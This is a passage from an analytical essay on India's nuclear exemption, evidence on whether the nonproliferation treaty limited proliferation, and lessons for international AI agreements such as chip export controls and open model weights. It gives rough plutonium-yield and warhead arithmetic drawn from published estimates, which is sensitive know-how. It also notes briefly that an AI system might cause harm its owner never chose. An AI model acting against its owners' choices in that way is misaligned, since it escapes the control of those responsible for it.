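According to *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis 2007), India's planners were aiming for 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. Six years after that deadline, India has less than half that capacity. Russia is the only foreign country to have completed power reactors in India since the exemption, and the first two, at Kudankulam, came from an earlier deal. American companies have built none since then, although their government did the most to win the exemption.

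The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents. In most countries only the operator of a power station pays for the damage. The Indian law let the operator recover its costs from a supplier whose equipment was faulty. Indian lawmakers had good reason to want this, after a gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. But foreign suppliers thought the risk too great, and an insurance pool set up in 2015 did not reassure them.

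India replaced the law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act (Oak and Budhwar, 2026, *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*). An operator can now claim against a supplier only if the contract between them allows it or the supplier intended the harm. Private Indian companies may build and own reactors for the first time, while the state keeps control of enrichment and reprocessing. Opposition members walked out of parliament, mainly over the loss of supplier liability, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*.

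The law caps the operator's own liability at between $12 million and $360 million, depending on the plant's size. CSIS's *Back in Play* warns that this may not cover a catastrophic accident. It also questions India's target of 100 gigawatts by 2047, because solar power with storage is much cheaper. In August 2026 the government said it would open the sector to established foreign reactor designs, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026). The law is still too new to have produced any reactors.

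Uranium was much easier to buy. India has imported it from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and in November 2026 Kazakhstan agreed to supply more, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China* (2026). India and Uzbekistan are also discussing a long-term arrangement, according to World Nuclear News' *India and Uzbekistan eye uranium deal as ties grow* (2026). India now wants to depend less on Canada, and Reevely's *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada’s nuclear lab is helping* (2026) describes work on a fuel that could reduce its purchases.

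Australia's change of policy shows how far the exemption altered exporters' standards. Australia had refused to sell uranium to India because India was outside the treaty (Mukherji, *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*, 2026), and it kept that policy immediately after the NSG's decision. It signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2014, and the two governments completed the arrangements for exports in July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Australia agrees to export uranium to India*, 2026).

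### Three groups admit India and one does not

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers goods for chemical and biological weapons, in 2018. All three require members to control their exports, so India's entry supports the prediction that the deal would improve its export controls. But the deal was only partly responsible, because India had passed its main law on such exports two months before the 2005 joint statement.

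India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. China, an NSG member, insisted that either new members belong to the nonproliferation treaty or the group first agree on criteria for admitting any state outside it. Several other members also had doubts about admitting India alone. In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, who had recently chaired the group, circulated a draft formula under which a state admitted from outside the treaty would agree not to block the admission of another, but members did not adopt it.

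India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still open. Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. India can already buy nuclear goods under the exemption, so in practice joining would give it a say in the rules and a veto, which it could use to keep Pakistan out.

### Pakistan's response

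Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal and did not get one, largely because of the Khan network. It continued to buy its reactors from China. In *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, Jaffer (2019) expresses the common Pakistani view that civil trade was a cover for strengthening India against China and that India's weapons programme benefits from the trade.

Since 2009, Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of weapon material. It can do so because the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-state body in Geneva where the talks would take place, works by consensus. Pakistan argues that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stocks of plutonium, and that the exemption lets India increase them further. Pakistan already wanted a treaty to cover existing stocks in the 1990s, so the exemption only hardened its position. The deadlock also suits India,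 which can keep its promise to support a treaty without stopping production.

### Does imported uranium free Indian uranium for bombs?

The critics' most serious argument was that selling India uranium would help its weapons program. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control analyst quoted by BASIC (2018), a British research group, warned that imports "would free up India's limited uranium reserves" for weapons. Inspectors can check that imported fuel stays in civil reactors, but they can't stop India from using the uranium this frees up for bombs.

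The Arms Control Association estimated India's yearly demand for uranium before the exemption.

| Use | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, if fully fuelled | 430 |
| CIRUS and Dhruva, which made weapons plutonium | 35 |
| Enrichment, mainly for submarine fuel | 10 |
| Total | 475 |

Indian mines were producing roughly 300 tonnes of uranium a year. If the military took its 45 tonnes first, the power reactors got 255, or 59 per cent of what they needed, which fits their poor output at the time. The shortage therefore affected electricity much more than weapons, and India did not need imports to keep its existing weapons programme going.

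A much larger programme would have needed more uranium. To make weapons-grade plutonium, operators remove the fuel early, after about 1,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne instead of the usual 7,000 or so. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the yield is

1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9 kg of plutonium per tonne of uranium

So a bomb with 5 kilograms of plutonium needs about 5.6 tonnes of uranium. One of India's 220-megawatt power reactors, which produces about 750 megawatts of heat, could make a lot of plutonium this way if it ran at full power for 255 days a year.

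| How the reactor runs | Uranium used in a year | Weapons-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| For electricity | 27 tonnes | None |
| For weapons | 191 tonnes | 172 kg, or about 34 bombs' worth |

Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* that the deal could lead India to produce more weapons material in its uninspected power reactors. Suppose, for illustration, that imports replaced 180 tonnes of Indian uranium a year in the inspected reactors. The mines could just about supply the remaining demand of 295 tonnes. Running one reactor for weapons would take an extra 164 tonnes, which India could have found only by leaving its other uninspected power stations badly short of fuel until the mines expanded.

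Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, replied that India already had all the uranium it needed. He put its reserves at 78,000 tonnes and calculated that its reactors would need at most about 35,700 tonnes over their remaining lives, even if the eight uninspected ones used a quarter of their cores to make plutonium for weapons. He attributed the shortage to too little mining and milling, which India was correcting. He added that India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could.

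Tellis was right that India was not building as many weapons as it could, but its uranium reserves could not ease the shortage until they were mined. The shortage also lasted longer than he expected. R. Rajaraman, a physicist who had worked on the study with Mian, told Sehgal (2019) that the shortage could still affect the military reactors. If so, more than a decade of imports had not given the weapons programme a comfortable surplus.

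The size of the arsenal is another check. India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium in 2008 was about 650 kilograms if the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors had run at 70 per cent of capacity, or 440 if they had run at 50 per cent. The table adds the plutonium they would have made since then at the same rates.

| | Reactors at 70% of capacity | Reactors at 50% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in 2008 | 650 kg | 440 kg |
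| CIRUS, 2009–2010 | 18 kg | 13 kg |
| Dhruva, 2009–2025 | 391 kg | 279 kg |
| Total | 1,059 kg | 732 kg |
| Warheads, at 5 kg each | 212 | 146 |

SIPRI's estimate of 190 Indian warheads falls within this range, so India could have built its whole arsenal without using its power reactors. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) found that most of the weapons plutonium came from dedicated reactors and a smaller amount from power reactors. India's arsenal has grown by seven or eight warheads a year since about 2010, while a single power reactor converted to weapons use could have supplied enough plutonium for more than 30 a year. Pakistan, which had no exemption, has also roughly doubled its arsenal in that time.

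These estimates cannot rule out a hidden stock of plutonium, and the warhead counts depend partly on assumed plutonium production. The public evidence supports only a modest version of the critics' argument. Imports let India run its power stations properly without taking uranium from the military, so it did not have to choose between electricity and weapons if it wanted a larger arsenal, but there is little sign that they made the arsenal grow faster. India also closed the CIRUS reactor under the deal, which had been making up to 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for nearly two bombs.

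The reactors that India kept out of the 2006 plan could make a larger difference. An Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly in October that the country's new fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam had started a chain reaction (*India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Independent physicists have estimated that it could produce about 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, around six times as much as Dhruva. India says the reactor is for electricity, but inspectors cannot verify this.

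## Measuring whether the incomplete regime worked

Judging the whole regime, like judging India's exemption, requires guessing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how many states would have the bomb today if governments had never signed the nonproliferation treaty. The closest evidence comes from old forecasts, comparisons between treaty members and non-members, and the behaviour of states whose rivals got the bomb.

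### Forecasts of 15 to 25 nuclear states

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 states had them. At the end of 1979 at most eight did, counting India, which had tested a single device, and South Africa, which had finished its first device weeks earlier.

After India's 1974 test, the CIA judged that ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an article on a history website. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired weapons afterwards, and South Africa gave them up, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today. Miller calculates that a new nuclear-armed state has appeared about every seven years on average, but none has appeared since North Korea's first test in 2006.

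The gap between 25 and nine is weak evidence for the treaty. Kennedy wanted support for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger. Analysts also find it much easier to judge which countries could build a bomb than which ones want to. Even if the forecasts were sound when they were made, later developments contributed to the gap, including alliances, export controls, wars and the end of the Soviet Union. The warnings themselves may have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by alarming governments that could act.

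A count of what states tried to do is more informative. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that over the whole nuclear age 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So more than half of the countries that launched a programme succeeded. The number of nuclear states stayed low mainly because so few countries launched one, and any explanation of the record has to account for why so few did.

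Even these counts are uncertain, because governments hide such programmes and researchers disagree about what qualifies as one. A second published summary of Bleek's paper gives a count of 16 programmes.

### Why treaty members are a biased sample

Treaty members have sought nuclear weapons far less often than non-members. But governments choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb had the least to lose by signing. This selection problem can produce a large difference between the two groups even if the treaty does nothing.

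Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and all of them join the treaty. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. Four in ten tempted countries outside the treaty start a weapons programme.

| | Members with programmes | Outsiders with programmes | Comparison of tempted countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty has no effect | 4 of 90 (4.4%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 against 4 of 10 |
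| The treaty halves the number of programmes | 2 of 90 (2.2%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 against 4 of 10 |

In the first row, members are one-ninth as likely as outsiders to have a programme, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Only the last column gives the right answer, and researchers can't calculate it without knowing which countries were tempted.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some members never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined under pressure from allies or for access to nuclear technology, and then found that inspections stood in their way. In a third group, one government signed and a later one regretted it. Members of all three groups have good reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. The ideal experiment would assign membership at random or rerun history without the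 treaty, but neither is possible. CSIS therefore suspects that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term economists use for questions that no available data can settle.

### What the statistical studies found

Most early studies handled the problem by adding control variables, such as a country's wealth and its record of military disputes. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 of them in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are so few programmes to study that reclassifying one or two can change a result.

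In their own study, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its measurable characteristics. They then paired members with non-members that looked very similar, including in their likelihood of ratifying. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

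That is a large effect, and CSIS considers it the most credible statistical estimate so far. But the matching accounts only for what the researchers could measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though a smaller one could still mean that they overstate the effect.

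Another problem probably makes the effect look too small. The treaty also affected the non-members in the comparison. Article III restricted what members could sell them, and some of their neighbours had promised not to arm. If those restraints made non-members less likely to seek a bomb, the comparison misses part of what the treaty achieved, because it measures only the effect of joining.

Another political scientist, Jeffrey Kaplow, asked in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014) whether members of a treaty are more likely to comply when other members do. The theory is that each government will keep its promise only if enough others keep theirs. Since it can't see what they are doing in secret, it judges by the treaty's record. In 1962 the UN asked governments on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that answered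 said they would do so only if their neighbours did too.

The data cover treaty members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. For each year, Kaplow took the number of members with a weapons programme and subtracted the number three years earlier. When this trend worsened by one country, the odds that a given member had a programme rose by a factor of

e^0.64 ≈ 1.9

with other influences held constant. For a country with a 1 per cent chance of having a programme, that means an increase to about 1.9 per cent, which hardly matters. For a country at 40 per cent, it means an increase to about 56 per cent. The treaty's record therefore matters mostly to the few members that are already tempted.

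Kaplow's main measure appears to count a country's own programme towards the trend that is supposed to explain it, which would produce some correlation automatically. A further test avoids this by counting only programmes outside the country's region, and the relationship still holds. That result also makes it less likely that members were simply arming against a dangerous neighbour. It can't rule out a shared cause, such as the doubts about American protection that spread in the 1970s, when several programmes began at about the same time.

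| Study | How it deals with selection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen earlier studies | Mostly control variables | Six found less proliferation among members, seven found mixed or no effects |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Matches members with similar non-members | 1.14% of members pursue weapons in a given year, against 6.65% of non-members |
| Kaplow | Mainly follows members over time | One more violator over three years nearly doubles the odds of a programme |

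Kaplow's result is directly relevant to the universalists' fear that holdouts destroy members' faith in the treaty. The study is evidence that cheating inside the treaty spreads. Its measure counts only members that cheat, which excludes the programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel, so it did not test whether an arsenal outside the treaty has the same effect.

Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), adds the history of Japan's nuclear debates to the statistics. China's 1964 test led Japanese officials to begin secret studies of a bomb, which continued into the early 1970s. Japan reviewed the question again in 1994 and 1995 and decided against building a bomb. Its officials listed damage to the nonproliferation regime among the drawbacks. They had other reasons, above all American protection, but this is unusually direct evidence that a government able to build a bomb took the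 treaty into account.

The same research found weaknesses in how the regime enforces its rules. Members are supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* found an average delay of nearly ten years. In 1995 only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. Many of the rest had no nuclear industry to inspect, so the gap was less dangerous than it sounds. The study also found that a state seeking the bomb was less likely to face sanctions or an attack if it had joined more of the regime's agreements. That makes it harder to argue that membership works by raising the penalty for cheating.

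Supporters of the treaty argue more simply that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. North Korea weakens this argument a little, because it separated some of its plutonium while a member. Kaplow counts 16 states, besides the five nuclear-weapon states, that had an active weapons programme at some time between 1968 and 2010.

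| Status during the programme | Programmes | Acquired the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the treaty for at least part of it | 9 | 1 (North Korea, after leaving) |
| Outside the treaty throughout | 7 | 4 (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa) |

Selection affects this comparison too, since a government determined to have a bomb would rather not sign the treaty, and Israel had assembled its first devices before the treaty existed. Still, a member that wants a bomb has to hide its work from inspectors, buy parts through smugglers and avoid large, conspicuous plants. Iraq, Libya and Syria all did these things, and none of them got a bomb.

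### Does one bomb lead to another?

An incomplete regime would fail quickly if every outsider's bomb led its rivals to build their own. The subtitle of Bleek's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?*, says that nuclear dominoes rarely fall. Miller thinks scholars have become too relaxed about the danger. In *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), he found that China's first test in 1964 led more governments to move towards a bomb than researchers had believed. Of these, only India ended up with an arsenal. Miller attributes this largely to the United States, which saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

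The two positions are closer than they look, because one is about bombs and the other is mostly about attempts. Six states have acquired nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. A rival followed with its own bomb in two of those cases, India after China and Pakistan after India. This record gives a rough value for r, the average number of further states that each new armed state leads to arm:

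r = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

At that rate, each new nuclear state leads to a total of about 1.5 armed states, including itself (1/(1 − 0.33)). Counting failed attempts, at least Taiwan's after China's test and Iraq's after Israel's bomb, doubles r to 0.67. These figures are very rough because they are based on only six cases. r might also have been higher without the treaty, sanctions and air strikes, and it could still rise if South Korea or Japan responds to North Korea by seeking its own weapons.

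Pakistan is the clearest case of imitation, though India's example determined the timing of its tests more than the existence of its arsenal. Its future leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. But he started the weapons programme in January 1972, more than two years before India tested anything and just after India had defeated Pakistan in a conventional war and helped East Pakistan break away to become Bangladesh. India's 1974 test made the programme more urgent. The effect of India's example is plainest in 1998, when Pakistan tested 17 days after India did, but by then Pakistan had long had the means to build a bomb.

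Kaplow's figures are consistent with this. Treaty members with a rival that had or sought nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to have a weapons programme, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. A recent war was a better predictor in the fuller version of the model. But the data cover only treaty members, so they leave out India and Pakistan.

### Alliances, pressure, cost and failure

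The most popular alternative to the treaty as an explanation for why states stayed non-nuclear is American protection. The United States renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that gave up the option of a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Miller describes the American method as a mix of coercion and reassurance, and gives it much of the credit for keeping allies non-nuclear when they doubted American promises.

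In Kaplow's data, though, members with a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were more likely to seek the bomb. This is probably also a selection effect, because countries in dangerous places look for both allies and weapons. South Korea, for example, had American protection because of the same threat that made it want a bomb.

The superpowers' pressure is hard to separate from the treaty, because the treaty was one of the ways they applied that pressure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation "collusion" in the title of an article discussed in the review forum that Maddux introduced. When the United States pressed an ally to drop a weapons project, the ally often showed that it had done so by ratifying the treaty. Crediting only the treaty, or only the pressure, divides what worked as one policy. Miller's finding on the threat of sanctions has the same problem.

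Cost explains much less. South Africa built six bombs for about $200 million, and North Korea built its own as one of the poorest countries in the world. Kaplow found no relationship between income per person and the pursuit of a bomb. A large or sophisticated arsenal is harder to build, but most governments that have some industry and badly want a few simple weapons could build them.

Technical failure explains why some programmes never produced a bomb. Libya ordered a nearly complete enrichment plant and never got it working, and Hymans's explanation, that meddling leaders ruined their own projects, fits several of the later cases. But technical failure can't explain why Germany, Japan, Sweden or Canada have no bomb, since all of them had the engineers to build one.

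The treaty probably had a real effect on a fairly small group of states that were tempted to build nuclear weapons, and that effect probably depended on great powers willing to back the treaty. The old forecasts exaggerate the effect, since many of the countries they listed would probably have stopped anyway. Nobody can say confidently whether the treaty prevented three additional nuclear states or ten.

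### What a count of states leaves out

Even when few states have nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war between two of them can be serious. India and Pakistan have fought at least three times since their 1998 tests in ways that could have got out of control.

In early 1999 Pakistani troops, many of them posing as local militants, secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and spent two months driving them out. It lost more than 500 soldiers, and Pakistan probably lost several hundred at least. India's government kept its air force from crossing the line, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton in Washington on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, an American official who attended, later wrote that intelligence had shown Pakistan preparing its nuclear missiles, which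 Pakistani officials deny.

Both sides' restraint gives some support to Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make governments cautious. But the bomb may also have made the operation look safe to the Pakistani generals who planned it, because they could expect India not to respond with a full invasion. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight a smaller one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compared pairs of nuclear-armed states and found that moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the chance of a military dispute. An increase of that size would raise a 2 per cent chance to 21 per cent. Most such disputes are far smaller than Kargil. The size of the increase is also less certain than its direction, because there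 are few nuclear-armed pairs to compare.

In February 2019, after a suicide attack on Indian police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded with air strikes and shot down an Indian jet. The crisis eased after Pakistan released the captured pilot.

The fighting in May 2025 went further. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan. Four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed before a ceasefire. According to SIPRI, several of the bases India hit probably have nuclear roles. One was Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On the last day Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but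 the defence minister then said none had taken place.

An attack on such a base is dangerous even if the attacker wants only to ground ordinary aircraft, because the other side may think that its nuclear forces are the target and that it must use them before it loses them. Neither government reached that point in 2025, and both took steps to avoid it. But India had kept its air force from crossing the Line of Control in 1999, and in 2025 it struck deeper into Pakistan than it had in 2019, so its earlier caution was not a fixed limit. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said the conflict challenged the logic of nuclear deterrence.

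A count of nuclear states also leaves out those that stop just short of a bomb, a condition researchers call latency. The treaty allows latency and, through Article IV, even helps states achieve it. An endorsement of Kaplow's book lists the treaty's role in fostering latency among the book's findings. By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent and still counted as a state without nuclear weapons.

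### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. On the first day the United States objected at length to Iran becoming one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The final draft was only eight pages long, and its fifteenth paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

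Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it is a member. The draft's "never" would also apply after a lawful withdrawal. The main objection was that the draft singled Iran out. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping the reference, and that an earlier version had condemned the attacks, as Iran wanted. Members also disagreed about other parts of the text, and again about Russia's war because of the risk to Ukraine's nuclear power plants.

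On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft forward, which spared every government from having to make the deciding objection. He said no single state had blocked it, because there had been no consensus to block. Before the conference he had warned that the treaty might lose its credibility after another failure.

Assessments since then have been bleak. SIPRI wrote in June that the regime was weakening, and Haggag called the outcome another blow to the treaty's central bargain. He cited the lack of a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February. In October the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as "becoming irrelevant".

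However, predictions of the treaty's collapse have a poor record. Kaplow (2022) recounts in *The Puzzle of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that analysts were sceptical when the treaty came into force and were still forecasting its imminent end 50 years later. Miller argued in 2024 that a surge of new nuclear states was less likely than many analysts thought. He was most worried about the Middle East, where he thought Iran might gamble that the United States and Israel lacked the will to go to war to stop it from building a bomb. The two countries attacked Iran in 2025, before any known Iranian decision to build one.

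The number of members with a weapons programme, which Kaplow used to calculate the three-year trend, is more reassuring than the conferences. Miller wrote in 2024 that no country without nuclear weapons was known to be actively developing them, and Iran is still the main doubtful case. But this count becomes reliable only years later. Syria's programme appears in Kaplow's data from 2001, but the public learned of it only after Israel bombed the reactor in 2007.

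## Applying the nuclear record to artificial intelligence

No treaty limits the capability of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems a state may build, so there are no holdouts yet. But researchers who fear an AI catastrophe have drafted such agreements, and several borrow from the nuclear regime. If governments adopted one, some states would probably refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

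Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that holdout states would do no harm only if they were cautious enough, too far behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. Nuclear history has an example of each. India has been fairly cautious about selling weapon technology, Libya never got its enrichment plant working, South Korea gave way to American pressure, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor. The nuclear regime has also survived four failures. All four outsiders got the bomb, but none has used it. The main dispute about AI is whether an agreement could survive even one such failure.

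### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Many of the lessons are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They think the nonproliferation treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states.

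Two proposals in the review deal directly with non-members. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would share the benefits of AI widely among participating states and restrict other states' access to essential inputs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a system for sharing the benefits. Any such arrangement would invite the complaint that it divides the world into two classes, which India has made about the nonproliferation treaty since 1968.

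Critics say the technologies are too different for the comparison to help. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is largely software, private companies develop it, and governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful because it shows which policies will not transfer. That is a fair defence, but the review selected works that make recommendations based on nuclear cases, so the 43 were unlikely to include any by writers who think the comparison is worthless.

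*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other arrangements, including the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Its clearest lesson is about verification. The biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. He thinks that checks built into AI chips could be manageable with enough preparation. Both findings are mainly about members, because a state that stays out does not have to admit inspectors. Only the last of the five lessons Wasil and colleagues list is about getting states to join, and it is that shared benefits encourage states to take part.

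### Seven features compared

Partial coverage was tolerable in the nuclear case partly because of the technology. The table compares it with advanced AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the danger from an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips from a handful of firms | Lower, while the suppliers cooperate |
| Visible facilities | Reactors are easy to see, centrifuge plants are not | Large data centres are easy to see, small ones are not | Lower for large projects, higher for small ones |
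| Ease of copying | A design is useless without the material | A trained model is a file | Higher |
| Capable actors | 17 countries have launched a weapons programme | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Lower for now |
| Role of firms | Governments run weapons programmes | Private companies build the leading models | Lower if the firms depend on foreign trade, otherwise higher |
| Speed of change | A bomb needs about as much material as it did decades ago | The computing needed for a given ability falls quickly | Higher |
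| Decision to use | Most of the danger comes from a decision to launch | A system might do harm that its owner never chose | Higher |

### Chips and the American export rules

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

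That is a narrower supply chain than nuclear exporters ever controlled. If each supplier refuses a suspicious order 95 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example about inverters, three suppliers will all refuse 86 per cent of the time, but eleven will all refuse only 57 per cent of the time. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so an outsider has to keep buying chips to maintain the value of its stock.

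The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to China, but its rules have changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added one on the weights of some unpublished models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The government later stopped enforcing some of the licence requirements for particular destinations. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales of certain chips to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

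A Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A new rule, announced on 16 November, is meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models this way. It requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, it also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion. The Khan network had earlier obtained centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia.

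The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). The administration is divided over how to regulate such sales, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), so the policy may change again. A single government can tighten or loosen its rules far faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which needs consensus.

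Many chips have got through anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an industry analysis, calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. One smuggled chip, like one smuggled centrifuge, is of very little use, but this many chips are enough for several large data centres.

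China is also a supplier and has its own export controls. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies may export only with a licence. One stated aim was to protect economic security.

The two leading AI powers therefore both see a case for controls, but they have not coordinated them. China's position is somewhat like France's in the early 1970s, when other nuclear exporters hesitated to refuse sales that France might make instead. China cannot yet match the best foreign chips, but it is building its own supply chain. Chip controls that China does not join could slow China and the states that depend on American suppliers, but they could not reliably contain states that China chose to supply.

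### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model but have much less effect on who can get one that somebody else has trained. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A warhead design is also information, but its buyer still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

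Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, and China's licensing rules have not stopped them. Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek's V3 model as near the state of the art in August 2025. Any outsider with enough chips can download such a model and run it.

This weakens the case for concentrating on outsiders. If a member of an AI agreement could still publish its models, every non-member would have them the same day. Article I of the nonproliferation treaty is the nuclear tool that fits best, since it restrains suppliers whether or not the recipient has joined. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover publication as well as sales and would work only for future models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the weights already released. Their draft would instead limit further training of existing models, which takes more computing power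 than using them.

Theft is a second route. Hatz discusses a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got past some of the tightest security of the time. Ord expects theft to keep rival AI teams close behind the leader too.

### What satellites can find

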